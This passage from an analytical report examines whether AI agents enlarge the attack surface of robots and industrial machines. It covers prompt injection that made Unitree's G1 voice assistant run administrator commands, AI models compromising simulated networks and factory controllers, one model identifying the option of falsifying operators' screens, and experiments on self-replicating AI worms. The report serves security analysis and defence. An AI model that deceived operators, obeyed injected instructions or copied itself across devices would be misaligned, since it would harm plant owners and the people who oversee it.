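Differences between manufacturers suggest that business decisions are a cause. Robotics engineer Lin Yipei told Qiao that about 80 per cent of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in the previous year. The company often shipped them with remote login and low-level control enabled for developers, while makers of mature products such as cars usually turn these functions off. But Basu and her colleagues still found many ordinary flaws in cars.

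However, the study of consumer robots can't show that AI adds no risk, because a search that doesn't include attacks on AI will find only ordinary flaws. CAI looked for network connections, wireless interfaces and weaknesses in apps and firmware. The study doesn't report any attempt to deceive the lawnmower's camera or lidar, and it doesn't describe any of the three robots as having a language model that a stranger could talk to.

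### When the AI is the way in

Darknavy has also taken over a Unitree humanoid by speaking to it, in a demonstration at Geekcon, a security event in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), a blog post, says that the researchers exploited a flaw in the robot's built-in AI agent. The hijacked robot then used short-range wireless to take over a second robot, which wasn't connected to the internet, in less than three minutes. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* relays much the same account. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would fail. The second robot heard no spoken command, so the attack probably spread through an ordinary wireless flaw.

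Darknavy's work on the G1 comes with more technical detail. heise's *39C3* reports on the company's talk at the Chaos Communication Congress. The G1 uses ChatGPT to interpret spoken commands, and the researchers used carefully worded sentences to get the model to run system commands with administrator rights, which gave them access to the whole operating system. They also showed that they could take control of another person's G1 by radio, because its remote control used no encryption and hardly any authentication. Unitree told them that it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware. *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao's summary of their talk, also describes a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

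The attacks on Unitree's robots therefore include several that need a language model and several that don't:

| Way in | What researchers showed | Would it exist without a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth set-up (UniPwn) | Full administrator access | Yes |
| Radio remote control | Control of another person's robot | Yes |
| Cloud service | Takeover of G1 robots connected to the internet | Yes |
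| Voice assistant | Full administrator access | No |
| Wireless link to a second robot at Geekcon | Takeover of a robot without internet | Probably |

The voice assistant belongs partly in both groups. The model followed instructions from someone it shouldn't have, which is prompt injection. But a voice assistant that makes a robot walk or wave doesn't need administrator rights, and granting them was an ordinary design mistake. If Unitree had restricted those rights, the same instructions might have made the robot walk but wouldn't have given access to its operating system.

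How much risk the model adds also depends on how many other ways in there are. Suppose an attacker succeeds through ordinary flaws with probability *a* and through the language model with probability *b*, and the two are independent. The model then increases the overall chance of success by

*b*(1 − *a*)

If *a* is 90 per cent and *b* is 50 per cent, the model adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of a break-in, because the attacker would usually have got in without it. If the manufacturer fixes most of the ordinary flaws and *a* falls to 10 per cent, the same model adds 45 points. Removing the AI from a badly protected robot would therefore reduce the risk little today, but the AI's share of the risk grows as the manufacturer fixes the other flaws.

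This calculation treats connectivity and the AI as separate, but often they aren't. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the G1's voice assistant needs an internet connection. If the owner connected the robot only to use the assistant, the connection exposes ordinary software flaws, but attackers can reach them because of the AI. If the robot would have been online anyway for its phone app and updates, the AI didn't add that risk. The window cleaner and the exoskeleton show that manufacturers also connect quite simple machines.

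### Failures between language and physics

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey, argues that many failures arise from the interaction between the language model and the older parts of the machine, rather than from either alone, even when each works as intended. For example, a model can perfectly understand a reasonable instruction such as "quickly grasp a fragile glass", but the fast movement may require more grip than friction can provide, so the glass slips.

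They describe a robot as three layers, each of which looks for the best answer by its own standard:

goal = the one that best fits the instruction

path = the one with the lowest cost for that goal, given the robot's estimate of its situation

motor commands = the ones with the lowest cost for that path, given the same estimate

Each layer passes on less information than it received. Suppose a dispatcher tells the pallet truck to take panes of glass to the cold store urgently. The model turns this into a destination and a request for speed. The path planner picks the fastest route, which has a sharp turn, and the controller follows it. The glass slides off because neither the planner nor the controller received any information about the load. Someone who could edit job orders might cause this by adding the word "urgent", which no filter for harmful language would block.

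Ma and colleagues cite EARBench, a test in which language models wrote plans that fulfilled their tasks but involved unstable placements, excessive speed or moving dangerously close to people. Such a test doesn't show how often a person or a conventional planner would make the same mistakes.

Some of the survey's argument also applies to machines without AI. Ma and colleagues, like Robey and colleagues, stress that whether an action is dangerous depends on the situation. That is also true of a robot arm that repeats one fixed movement, because it will hit anything left in its path. But engineers know the movement in advance and can fence off the arm. They can't test every combination of instruction and situation that a language-driven robot may meet.

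Most of the failures in this part of the survey are also accidents. They add to the attack surface only if an outsider can cause them, as with the edited job order. Ma and colleagues make a good case that a robot would still be unsafe if every ordinary flaw and jailbreak were removed. Their claim that attackers would gain much from the remaining failures is less well supported, because the survey doesn't measure that.

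Most people who work on agent security think something is new. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents widely agreed that AI agents present novel security threats, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, similarly writes in its filing, *Agent Security RFI*, that many of the questions are old, but that agents interpret instructions while traditional software executes predefined ones.

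These are opinions rather than measurements, and the wording of the request may have influenced them. NIST's list of topics began with "unique security threats" to AI agents, which prompts people to name some. The responses were also about AI agents in general, not robots.

Still, both parts of the respondents' view fit the attacks on the G1. Authentication, an old principle, would have protected the robot's radio link. Authentication would help less against the calendar attack on Google's assistant, because a login check verifies who is speaking to the assistant but not whether the text it retrieves should be able to open a window.

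### Replacing a person who can also be deceived

An attacker could phone a plant's control room, claim to be the maintenance supervisor and ask the operator to open a valve. If an agent runs the plant instead, the attacker might put the same request in a work order. The replacement objection is that these are versions of the same attack, and the agent has only replaced the operator as the target.

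FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lends some support to this, although the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, wrote it as a warning about agents. It compares hijacking an agent to reflexive control, a Russian Cold War technique for getting people to act against their own interests while believing they are serving them. In the pallet truck calculation, too, counting the driver's eyes and ears as entry points removed almost all of the difference between her and the agent.

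But people and agents differ in ways that a count of entry points leaves out:

| | Human driver or plant operator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | In person, by phone or by message, mostly during a shift | Through any source it reads, at any hour |
| Repeatability | May remember a failed trick and warn colleagues | May treat each new attempt as the first |
| Identical copies | Each person reacts differently | Every machine with the same model shares its mistakes |
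| Suspicion | Can question a strange order, but gets tired and may trust a uniform | Doesn't get tired, but may accept a strange order in the right format |
| Accountability | Can lose a job or go to prison, but also take a bribe or give in to a threat | Has nothing to lose and can't take a bribe; its owner and maker answer for it |

Repeatability can matter more than how easy each is to fool. Suppose a trick has a 10 per cent chance of fooling an operator, but each time it fails there is a 50 per cent chance that she reports it and the attacker has to stop. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of success is

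0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 18.2 per cent

Now suppose an agent is much harder to fool, so that each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, but it never reports anything. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2 per cent for one attempt, 18.3 per cent for ten and 86.7 per cent for a hundred. This agent is safer against an attacker who tries once, about as safe against one who tries ten times, and much less safe against one who keeps trying.

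The owner could change this by having software report suspicious inputs. If it catches half of the failed attempts and the attacker then has to stop, the chance of success against the agent falls to 3.9 per cent, however long the attacker is willing to continue. The agent is then safer than the operator in every case. These numbers are invented, but they show that comparing how often people and models fall for a single trick could give the wrong answer.

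Bribery doesn't disappear with the driver either. An attacker can't bribe the agent, but he can bribe someone who maintains it. Suppose a warehouse has 40 drivers, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of being bought or threatened into misusing a truck. That gives an average of 0.4 misused trucks a year. If three administrators can change the software on all 40 driverless trucks, and each carries the same risk, the average is

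3 × 0.01 × 40 = 1.2 trucks a year

The owner would see such a case about once every 33 years instead of once every two and a half, but it could affect every truck. If two administrators had to approve each change, and their risks were independent, the average would fall to about 0.012 trucks.

Replacing a human operator with an AI agent can make attackers harder to hold accountable. A driver paid to crash a truck knows beforehand that she will have to explain herself to the police, whereas a stranger who uses a false sign to mislead an agent driving the truck may be gone before it arrives. But an agent can keep a complete record of what it read and did, which may make it easier to find out how an attack happened.

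### When the exchange makes things worse

The attack surface clearly grows overall when the machine previously had no operator whom an outsider could reach. A server can't send commands to someone pushing an ordinary lawnmower, and nobody could take over 267 pushed mowers at once. The attack surface also grows when an agent joins a person instead of replacing her. If a plant keeps its operator to supervise the agent, an attacker can try to deceive either one, and the operator may become less attentive as she gets used to the agent being right. She may also catch some of the agent's mistakes, so each way of attacking the plant could do less harm even though there are more of them.

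An agent that replaces human drivers in a closed warehouse can reduce the attack surface. Suppose it accepts only signed orders from one dispatch system, has no microphone and ignores text on signs. Visitors can no longer mislead drivers by talking to them, and outsiders can no longer send false instructions to drivers' phones. If two people must approve changes to the agent and software reports failed attacks, the owner has probably gained more security than he has lost.

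We don't know whether replacing a taxi's human driver with an AI raises or lowers the overall risk from attackers. A passenger can threaten a human driver with a knife, and someone dressed as a police officer can send him down a side street. A knife threat won't work on a self-driving taxi, but the taxi may respond to a sticker that a person would ignore. To compare the risks, we would need to know how often attackers try each method and how often each one works on real drivers and real taxis.

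Ma and colleagues point out that the attacks on a car's internal network by Koscher, Miller and others override a human driver too. That route exists whether a human or an AI is driving, so it explains little of the difference in risk between them.

### An experiment with three controllers

An experiment could separate the risk added by the AI from the risk added by ordinary software and connectivity by testing one machine under the control of fixed automation, a human operator and an AI agent in turn. The motors, speed limits and physical protections would have to stay the same. The same teams of attackers would get the same access, time and number of attempts with each controller, and an attack would count only if it produced a specified physical result. The researchers would test each controller twice, once with the ordinary network flaws present and once with them fixed.

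Comparing the agent with fixed automation would then show what the AI adds to a machine with the same connections. Comparing it with the human operator would test the replacement objection. Comparing the agent's results before and after the repairs would show how much of the risk came from ordinary flaws. If the agent needs a connection that the other controllers don't, the researchers would have to test it with and without that connection, or they would hide some of the risk that comes with using the AI.

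All three also have to be able to do the task. Fixed automation can carry pallets along a painted line, but on a task that simple the agent may look like an unnecessary risk. Fixed automation can't find a misplaced pallet from a spoken description, so it can't be compared with the agent on that harder task.

Another difficulty is that human operators who expect to be deceived are more suspicious than usual, so they shouldn't know when an attack is coming. But the researchers can't secretly trick someone into causing a dangerous movement, so they would need a simulator or a machine that can't hurt anyone.

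The experiment would also need about 200 independent trials per version, or 1,200 in all, to distinguish a 10 per cent success rate from a 20 per cent one by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference). Repeating one trick on one model 200 times wouldn't count as 200 independent trials.

Among these robot assessments, Darknavy's work on the G1 comes closest to showing whether the AI adds the risk, because Darknavy attacked one type of robot both through its language model and through routes that don't need it. But Darknavy showed only that each route exists. It didn't measure success rates or compare the AI with a human operator or fixed automation. The study of consumer robots compared people with AI only as attackers. An outside team assessed the exoskeleton by hand in about five hours and got results similar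 to CAI's.

Even a smaller test would help. Researchers could take several G1 robots with the Bluetooth, radio and cloud flaws fixed or blocked, turn off the voice assistant on half of them, and give attackers the same amount of time with each robot. Any difference between the two halves in how many robots the attackers took over would come from the assistant and the access Unitree gave it.

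## Does faster automation help attackers or defenders?

The AI tool that helped researchers find 38 flaws in consumer robots could help both attackers and manufacturers. Which side gains more depends on how quickly attackers find and use flaws, and how quickly defenders detect and repair them. With physical agents, the speed of the control loop also matters, because a truck that makes ten decisions a second can hit somebody before a supervisor notices a problem.

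### Attacks before generative AI

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* that attackers automated their work long ago. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without help. In 1988, the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet within a day. In 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting.

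In the most damaging break-ins, people still do much of the work once they are inside a network. The security company CrowdStrike measures their speed as breakout time, the average time an attacker takes to move from the first compromised computer to another one or to gain higher access rights. Hutchins cites its 2025 figure of 29 minutes, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. Breakout times were already falling steadily before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and he sees little evidence that AI has driven the fall since then.

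Attackers can also speed up by organising better. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time before this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, which doesn't require AI. Kutscher adds that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

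Hutchins also claims that most attackers aren't adopting generative AI, but the evidence here is less clear. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers who used the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign against the print management software PaperCut in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents. The agents first broke in after less than four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. A few campaigns like these show what one well-prepared attacker can do but not what most attackers do, so Hutchins may still be right.

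### What a time-to-exploit of minus seven days means

Time-to-exploit is the time from a patch's release to the first known attack using the flaw it fixes. If the attack comes first, the number is negative, and security researchers call the flaw a zero-day. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's averages as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. The three flaws attackers used most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft.

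An average of minus 7 doesn't mean that defenders usually have no time. Suppose attackers use nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The average is

(9 × 5 − 115) ÷ 10 = −7 days

although defenders had five days to install nine of the ten patches. The median, the middle value, would be 5. Kutscher calls Mandiant's figure a mean, while xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a personal website that charts the series, interprets it as a median.

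Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5, so attackers seem to be getting faster by this measure.

Time-to-exploit also excludes flaws with no known exploitation. Rapid7, a security vendor, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but 0.8 per cent of the number disclosed. Kutscher doesn't explain which flaws Mandiant's mean includes, so some of the change since 2018 could come from a change in the mix of flaws.

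Patching quickly helps even after the first attack. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited the Microsoft SharePoint flaw before a patch existed, and three more did so afterwards. An owner who installed the patch at once could have kept out the later groups.

### From three runs in ten to every run

Hutchins's best evidence against the threat from AI attackers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, AISI had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with weak security and no defenders. The model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000 and pointed out that a criminal could hire several people for that.

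AISI's later results have overtaken these figures. They come from several simulated networks:

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

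The Zero Energy results came out in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with encrypted or signed internal traffic, endpoint protection and a separate workstation for administrators. The network's builders hadn't planted a route for the attacker to find. OpenAI's two Astra models devised new techniques and built their own tools to get administrator control of the research systems. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the run counts above, which exclude one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent.

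The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, about a fiftieth of Hutchins's lowest estimate for Mythos. Much of that difference comes from the price of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) rather than from hacking skill. Hutchins assumed at least $25 per million tokens, while AISI's figures work out at about $2.30, which alone makes the newer attack about 11 times cheaper. The newer model also used 73 million tokens instead of 100 million, and there were no failed attempts to pay for. Hutchins's argument that people are cheaper no longer holds at $168, whatever the reason for the lower price.

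His argument about speed holds up better. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for the newer model, which may be its fastest run. Human criminals take 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they compromise to another, but that is only one step of an attack, and the network usually has worse security. The models' advantage is that they can work through the night and an attacker can run many at once.

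The test left out much of what would stop an attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a configuration error gave the models access to internal systems at the start. AISI also disabled Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords from attackers, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Credential Guard is one of the main protections that Hutchins recommends, so the result doesn't show whether his advice would have stopped the models. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models probably have abilities that the test didn't bring out.

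### AI attacks on simulated plants

Breaking into an office network doesn't by itself operate any physical equipment. AISI has a separate simulation, called Cooling Tower, for operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, but warned that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking such equipment. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, both Mythos and GPT-5.5 got stuck in the ordinary office computers they had to get through to reach the control system.

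Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* says that Mythos completed Cooling Tower in about 3 of 10 attempts in May, but marks the figure as unconfirmed.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen let AI models attack an isolated laboratory copy of a factory. The copy had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Booz Allen gave the models only the network's address ranges. They achieved all eight goals, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it. One model needed just over 16 minutes to get from the network's edge into the zone that controls the machinery.

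The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could. Firewalls and other protections slowed them down or set off alarms. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting once kept a motor from starting. The models also needed a person's approval before any physical action. The test therefore shows that AI can quickly prepare an attack on machinery, but not what would happen if it acted alone against a defended plant.

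Another vendor, Frenos, tested only attack planning. Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that three leading commercial models produced workable plans against simulated water and power systems in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. The best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, did so in 36.2 per cent. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have, so the planning success rate is weak evidence of how many attacks would work.

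### When both sides speed up

Cosandal and colleagues show mathematically that one side can gain even if AI doubles the speed of both attackers and defenders.

In their model, new flaws appear at a steady average rate. The defender takes some time to discover each flaw, which then joins a queue of flaws waiting for repair. Attackers also find the flaw, and each active attacker attracts others, for example by sharing a working method. An attacker exploits the flaw once and then leaves. Two differences matter most:

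attacker growth = attraction rate − departure rate

spare patching rate = patching rate − rate at which flaws arrive

The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the defender's discovery rate and spare patching rate are both higher than attacker growth. If *d* is the discovery rate, *s* the spare patching rate, *g* attacker growth, *r* the departure rate and *n* the rate at which new attackers turn up by themselves, the formula is

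expected exploits = (*rn*/*g*) × [(*ds*/((*d* − *g*)(*s* − *g*)) − 1)/*g* − 1/*d* − 1/*s*]

Take a robot manufacturer whose software gains one new flaw a month. Its engineers can patch three a month, and they discover each flaw at a rate of 1, which means after one month on average. Each attacker attracts 1.5 others a month and leaves at a rate of 1, and one new attacker a month turns up independently. These numbers are invented. Attacker growth is then 0.5, below the discovery rate of 1 and the spare patching rate of 2, and the formula gives

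2 × [(2/0.75 − 1)/0.5 − 1 − 0.5] = 3.7 exploits per flaw

If AI doubles the rates of attraction, discovery and patching, while flaws still arrive at 1 a month and attackers still leave at a rate of 1, attacker growth quadruples from 0.5 to 3 − 1 = 2. The discovery rate only doubles, from 1 to 2, so it no longer exceeds attacker growth, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

This happens because of the few flaws that the defender takes very long to find. Before the doubling, the chance that a flaw is still undiscovered after *t* months is e⁻ᵗ, while the number of attackers grows roughly as e⁰·⁵ᵗ. Their product shrinks as *t* increases, so very old flaws add little to the average. After the doubling, the chance shrinks exactly as fast as the number of attackers grows, so every further month adds about as much to the average as the month before, without end.

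The result depends on which rates AI changes:

| | No AI | Attraction, discovery and patching doubled | Departure doubled as well | Every rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Discovery rate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spare patching rate | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 3.7 | Infinite | 3.2 | 3.7 |

(The doubled columns also double the rate at which new attackers turn up.)

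If every rate doubles, each flaw still leads to 3.7 exploits, but they happen in half the time. Twice as many flaws appear each year, so the manufacturer would face about 88 exploits a year instead of 44.

In the third column, attackers exploit flaws twice as fast as in the second, yet the expected number of exploits falls from infinity to 3.2, because the model assumes that an attacker who has exploited a flaw leaves and stops attracting others. A real attacker might publish the method before leaving or use it on another victim. Cosandal and colleagues kept the rates of departure and flaw arrival fixed to isolate the effect of the other rates, but AI could well speed up both.

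A real flaw also can't have infinitely many exploits, because attackers run out of machines. In a second version of the paper's model, attackers' ability to attract others fades with time. If it starts at 1.5 a month and fades at a rate of 0.5, the formula gives at most about 20 exploits per flaw, however slowly the defender works. The sudden jump to infinity therefore depends on that ability not fading. This assumption may suit devices that stay in service for years without updates, since Hutchins notes that WannaCry still circulates nine years after its release.

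The slower of the two defences, discovery and patching, limits how much the manufacturer can reduce exploits. With the rates in the first column, moving half a unit of effort from patching to discovery would cut the expected exploits from 3.7 to 2.3, assuming that both cost the same. An AI that finds flaws earlier would therefore help this manufacturer much more than one that writes patches faster.

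*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model that treats each flaw as a race, which ends when somebody either patches the flaw or exploits it for the first time. The model counts at most one exploit per flaw, so it can't produce an infinite number. The paper still finds that successful exploits can increase more than proportionally when AI speeds up both sides equally, because a defender with a fixed team has less time for each flaw as the backlog grows, while an attacker has more flaws to choose from.

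Yun and colleagues also compared their model with data on over 4,000 flaws in open-source software. Repair times were heavy-tailed, meaning a few flaws stayed open far longer than average. The first model therefore looks too optimistic, because with heavy-tailed repair times its expected number of exploits would be infinite for any positive attacker growth.

### Why a machine takes longer to repair than a website

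Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the latest Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Few organisations come close to that speed. xm4ch1ne cites figures from the security company Edgescan showing that serious flaws in web software take roughly 48 to 76 days to fix, with no improvement over the years. Those figures don't cover vehicles or industrial controllers, where more steps are needed before a patch takes effect.

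A website's owner can install a patch at night and undo it in the morning if something breaks. If a patch makes a car's brake controller respond a twentieth of a second later, a car at 50 km/h travels another 70 centimetres before it starts to brake. The manufacturer therefore has to test the change on the machine and may have to show a certifier that it is still safe. The operator then has to find a time to stop the machine and install the patch. A chemical plant that runs day and night may stop once a year.

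Suppose a manufacturer needs 30 days to write a patch and 60 to test it and get it approved. The plant stops once a year, so a finished patch waits about 182 days on average:

30 + 60 + 182 = 272 days

An AI that writes the patch in one day would cut the total by 11 per cent, to 243 days. If the plant stopped every month, the average wait would fall to 15 days and the total to 105, without any AI. Faster testing would also help, but simulated tests can replace those on the machine only if the certifier accepts them.

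Some devices never get a patch. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, says in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that people patch a home router by throwing it away and buying a new one. The remote control of Unitree's G1 robot has the same problem. The NCSC advises organisations to take systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them. This may be reasonable for a heating controller, but a robot that needs a server to interpret speech would lose a feature its owner paid for.

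AI companies can give defenders a head start by restricting who may use their most capable models, but that head start has been short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos about a month after Anthropic unveiled it. Open-weight models lag the best ones by four to six months, according to the NCSC. In the plant example, writing and approving the patch takes three months, so a six-month head start leaves three months to install it. Because the plant has to wait for its yearly stop to install the patch, it would have about a one in four chance of doing so in time. A web company with the same head start could always install the patch in time.

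### Automated repair

Defenders have some strong results too. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source software for the final in August 2025. According to DARPA's announcement, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted.

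These totals cover seven systems, and a company using only one would probably have found fewer. Contest software also suits automation, because a computer can rebuild it, run it and check within minutes whether a patch works. Google DeepMind has used its repair agent, CodeMender, on software in actual use. It reported in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, after people had reviewed each one. The review keeps bad patches out, but the number of reviewers limits the number of fixes.

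Software can also decide which flaws to repair first. Yun and colleagues trained a program to shift repair effort between busy and quiet periods, then tested it in a simulation using the history of their open-source flaws. The average number of unrepaired flaws fell by more than 90 per cent on the same overall budget. The simulation let effort move freely, but a plant's engineers can't move next year's maintenance shutdown to a week with many new flaws.

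Attackers need far less approval than defenders. An exploit may still be worth using if it crashes half of its targets, but no operator would install a patch that did this to its robots. Defenders own the machines, though, so they can test an AI's patches on a spare robot or look at source code that outsiders don't have. They can also remove an entry point, for example by closing an unused service, and then the attacker's speed no longer matters there. Hutchins similarly argues for limiting access rights and separating networks, which he considers more important than any AI defence.

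### A worm that carries its own model

If an AI attacker runs on a company's servers, the company can cut off its account. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic examined whether an AI worm could avoid this by running on the devices it infects. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the experiments.

The team first connected 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran one AI model across all of them at 0.39 tokens per second. They then asked small models to set themselves up on unfamiliar hardware, and one model succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware.

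The last experiment tested whether an AI agent placed on one of eight networked, simulated Android devices could copy itself to the others. An agent running on GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was far too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. No other open-weight model completed the sequence by itself. The experiment therefore didn't show that an AI model could copy itself from one cheap device to the next.

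The researchers had also left the devices without passwords, as Scripps News reports, so the break-in was easy. They expect small models to reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026, based on past rates of improvement. But at the speed measured on the television boxes, a small model would still take at least 28 hours to set itself up on a new device.

Ten doublings turn one infected device into 1,024. SQL Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, would need 85 seconds. An AI worm that doubled every two days would need 20 days. It would also have to move files of several gigabytes, and TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* notes that this traffic would be easy to see. If the worm tried to hide, it would spread even more slowly.

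Slow spread gives defenders time to use ordinary measures. When internet providers quarantined homes with devices infected by the earlier worm Mirai, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when providers didn't notify customers, according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. At constant rates, quarantine clears about 18 per cent of infections a day, compared with 10 per cent without notification. A worm that would double every five days if no infections were cleared grows by about 14 per cent a day, so it would die out with quarantine and keep spreading without it. But restarting a device usually removed Mirai, so a worm that survived restarts would be harder to clear.

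Other researchers have had more success on office networks. CyberMaterial's *AI-Powered Worm Prototype Spreads* reports that a University of Toronto team's worm, which used a free model on local hardware, compromised 27 of 33 systems in a simulated company within seven days. It spread through known flaws and reused passwords. Office computers suit such a worm better than television boxes do, because some have powerful graphics processors.

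Nobody in these experiments infected a vehicle or robot. In Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior*, Giuseppe Serio of the vehicle security company Upstream says a worm that did so might use computing power that the machine needs for perception or planning, so the machine could recognise an obstacle too late. The worm would not need to control the steering or brakes, which often have separate controllers. It would also spread more easily among robots that share a warehouse network and one management system than among cars with well-separated systems.

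### When the machine is faster than its supervisor

An attacker may spend hours getting into a truck's software, but the harmful movement can be over in a second. Suppose an AI agent drives the truck at 2 metres a second and makes ten decisions a second, and a remote supervisor needs five seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and press the stop button. By then the agent has made 50 decisions and the truck has travelled 10 metres. If better software cut the supervisor's response time to three seconds, the truck would still travel 6 metres.

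Other machines give people more time. A large tank may take an hour to overheat after somebody closes a cooling valve, and an operator could easily reopen the valve in that time if she knew it was closed. In the Booz Allen test, however, one model identified the option of sending commands to the controllers while falsifying the operators' screens. If her screen showed a normal temperature, the operator would have no reason to reopen the valve.

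Hutchins recommends automatic responses for office networks, where an alert about stolen passwords should cut the computer off immediately, without waiting for a person. This needs no AI, and an employee loses a few minutes' work if the alarm is false. But as Serio points out, an operator can't simply switch off a vehicle or industrial machine in the middle of a critical task. A robot may have to finish its movement, and a car has to reach a safe place to stop.

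Attackers can also use an automatic response to cause damage if they know what triggers it. Suppose each automatic stop costs a plant $10,000 and each real attack it prevents would have cost $1 million. In a normal year, the system stops the plant 51 times, once for a real attack and 50 times by mistake. The stops cost $510,000 and save $1 million, so they are worthwhile. If an attacker triggers another 200 stops, the total cost rises to $2.51 million, but the savings are still $1 million. The extra stops alone cost the plant $2 million, twice as much as the real attack would have.

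The plant could respond by making the system less sensitive, which might be what the attacker wanted. It could also make the automatic response less disruptive. Serio suggests restricting a suspicious machine's communication with the rest of the fleet while keeping the connections it needs to operate safely. The pallet truck could refuse new software and messages from other trucks and slow to walking pace, while a person decides whether to stop it completely. A false alarm would then delay a delivery instead of blocking an aisle.

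## How often have such systems been attacked outside the laboratory?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks on cars and robots described so far, usually on machines they owned or had permission to test. This section doesn't count authorised demonstrations, such as the Jeep experiment and the hijacked humanoid at Geekcon. Attacks by other people fall into three groups. In a malicious takeover, someone controls a machine's movements without permission. In a disruption without intrusion, people stop or divert a machine without breaking into its software. In the third group, attackers use a machine to steal data or watch its owner.

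| Case | Date | Group | Counts as an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cones on robotaxis, San Francisco | 2023 | Disruption | Yes |
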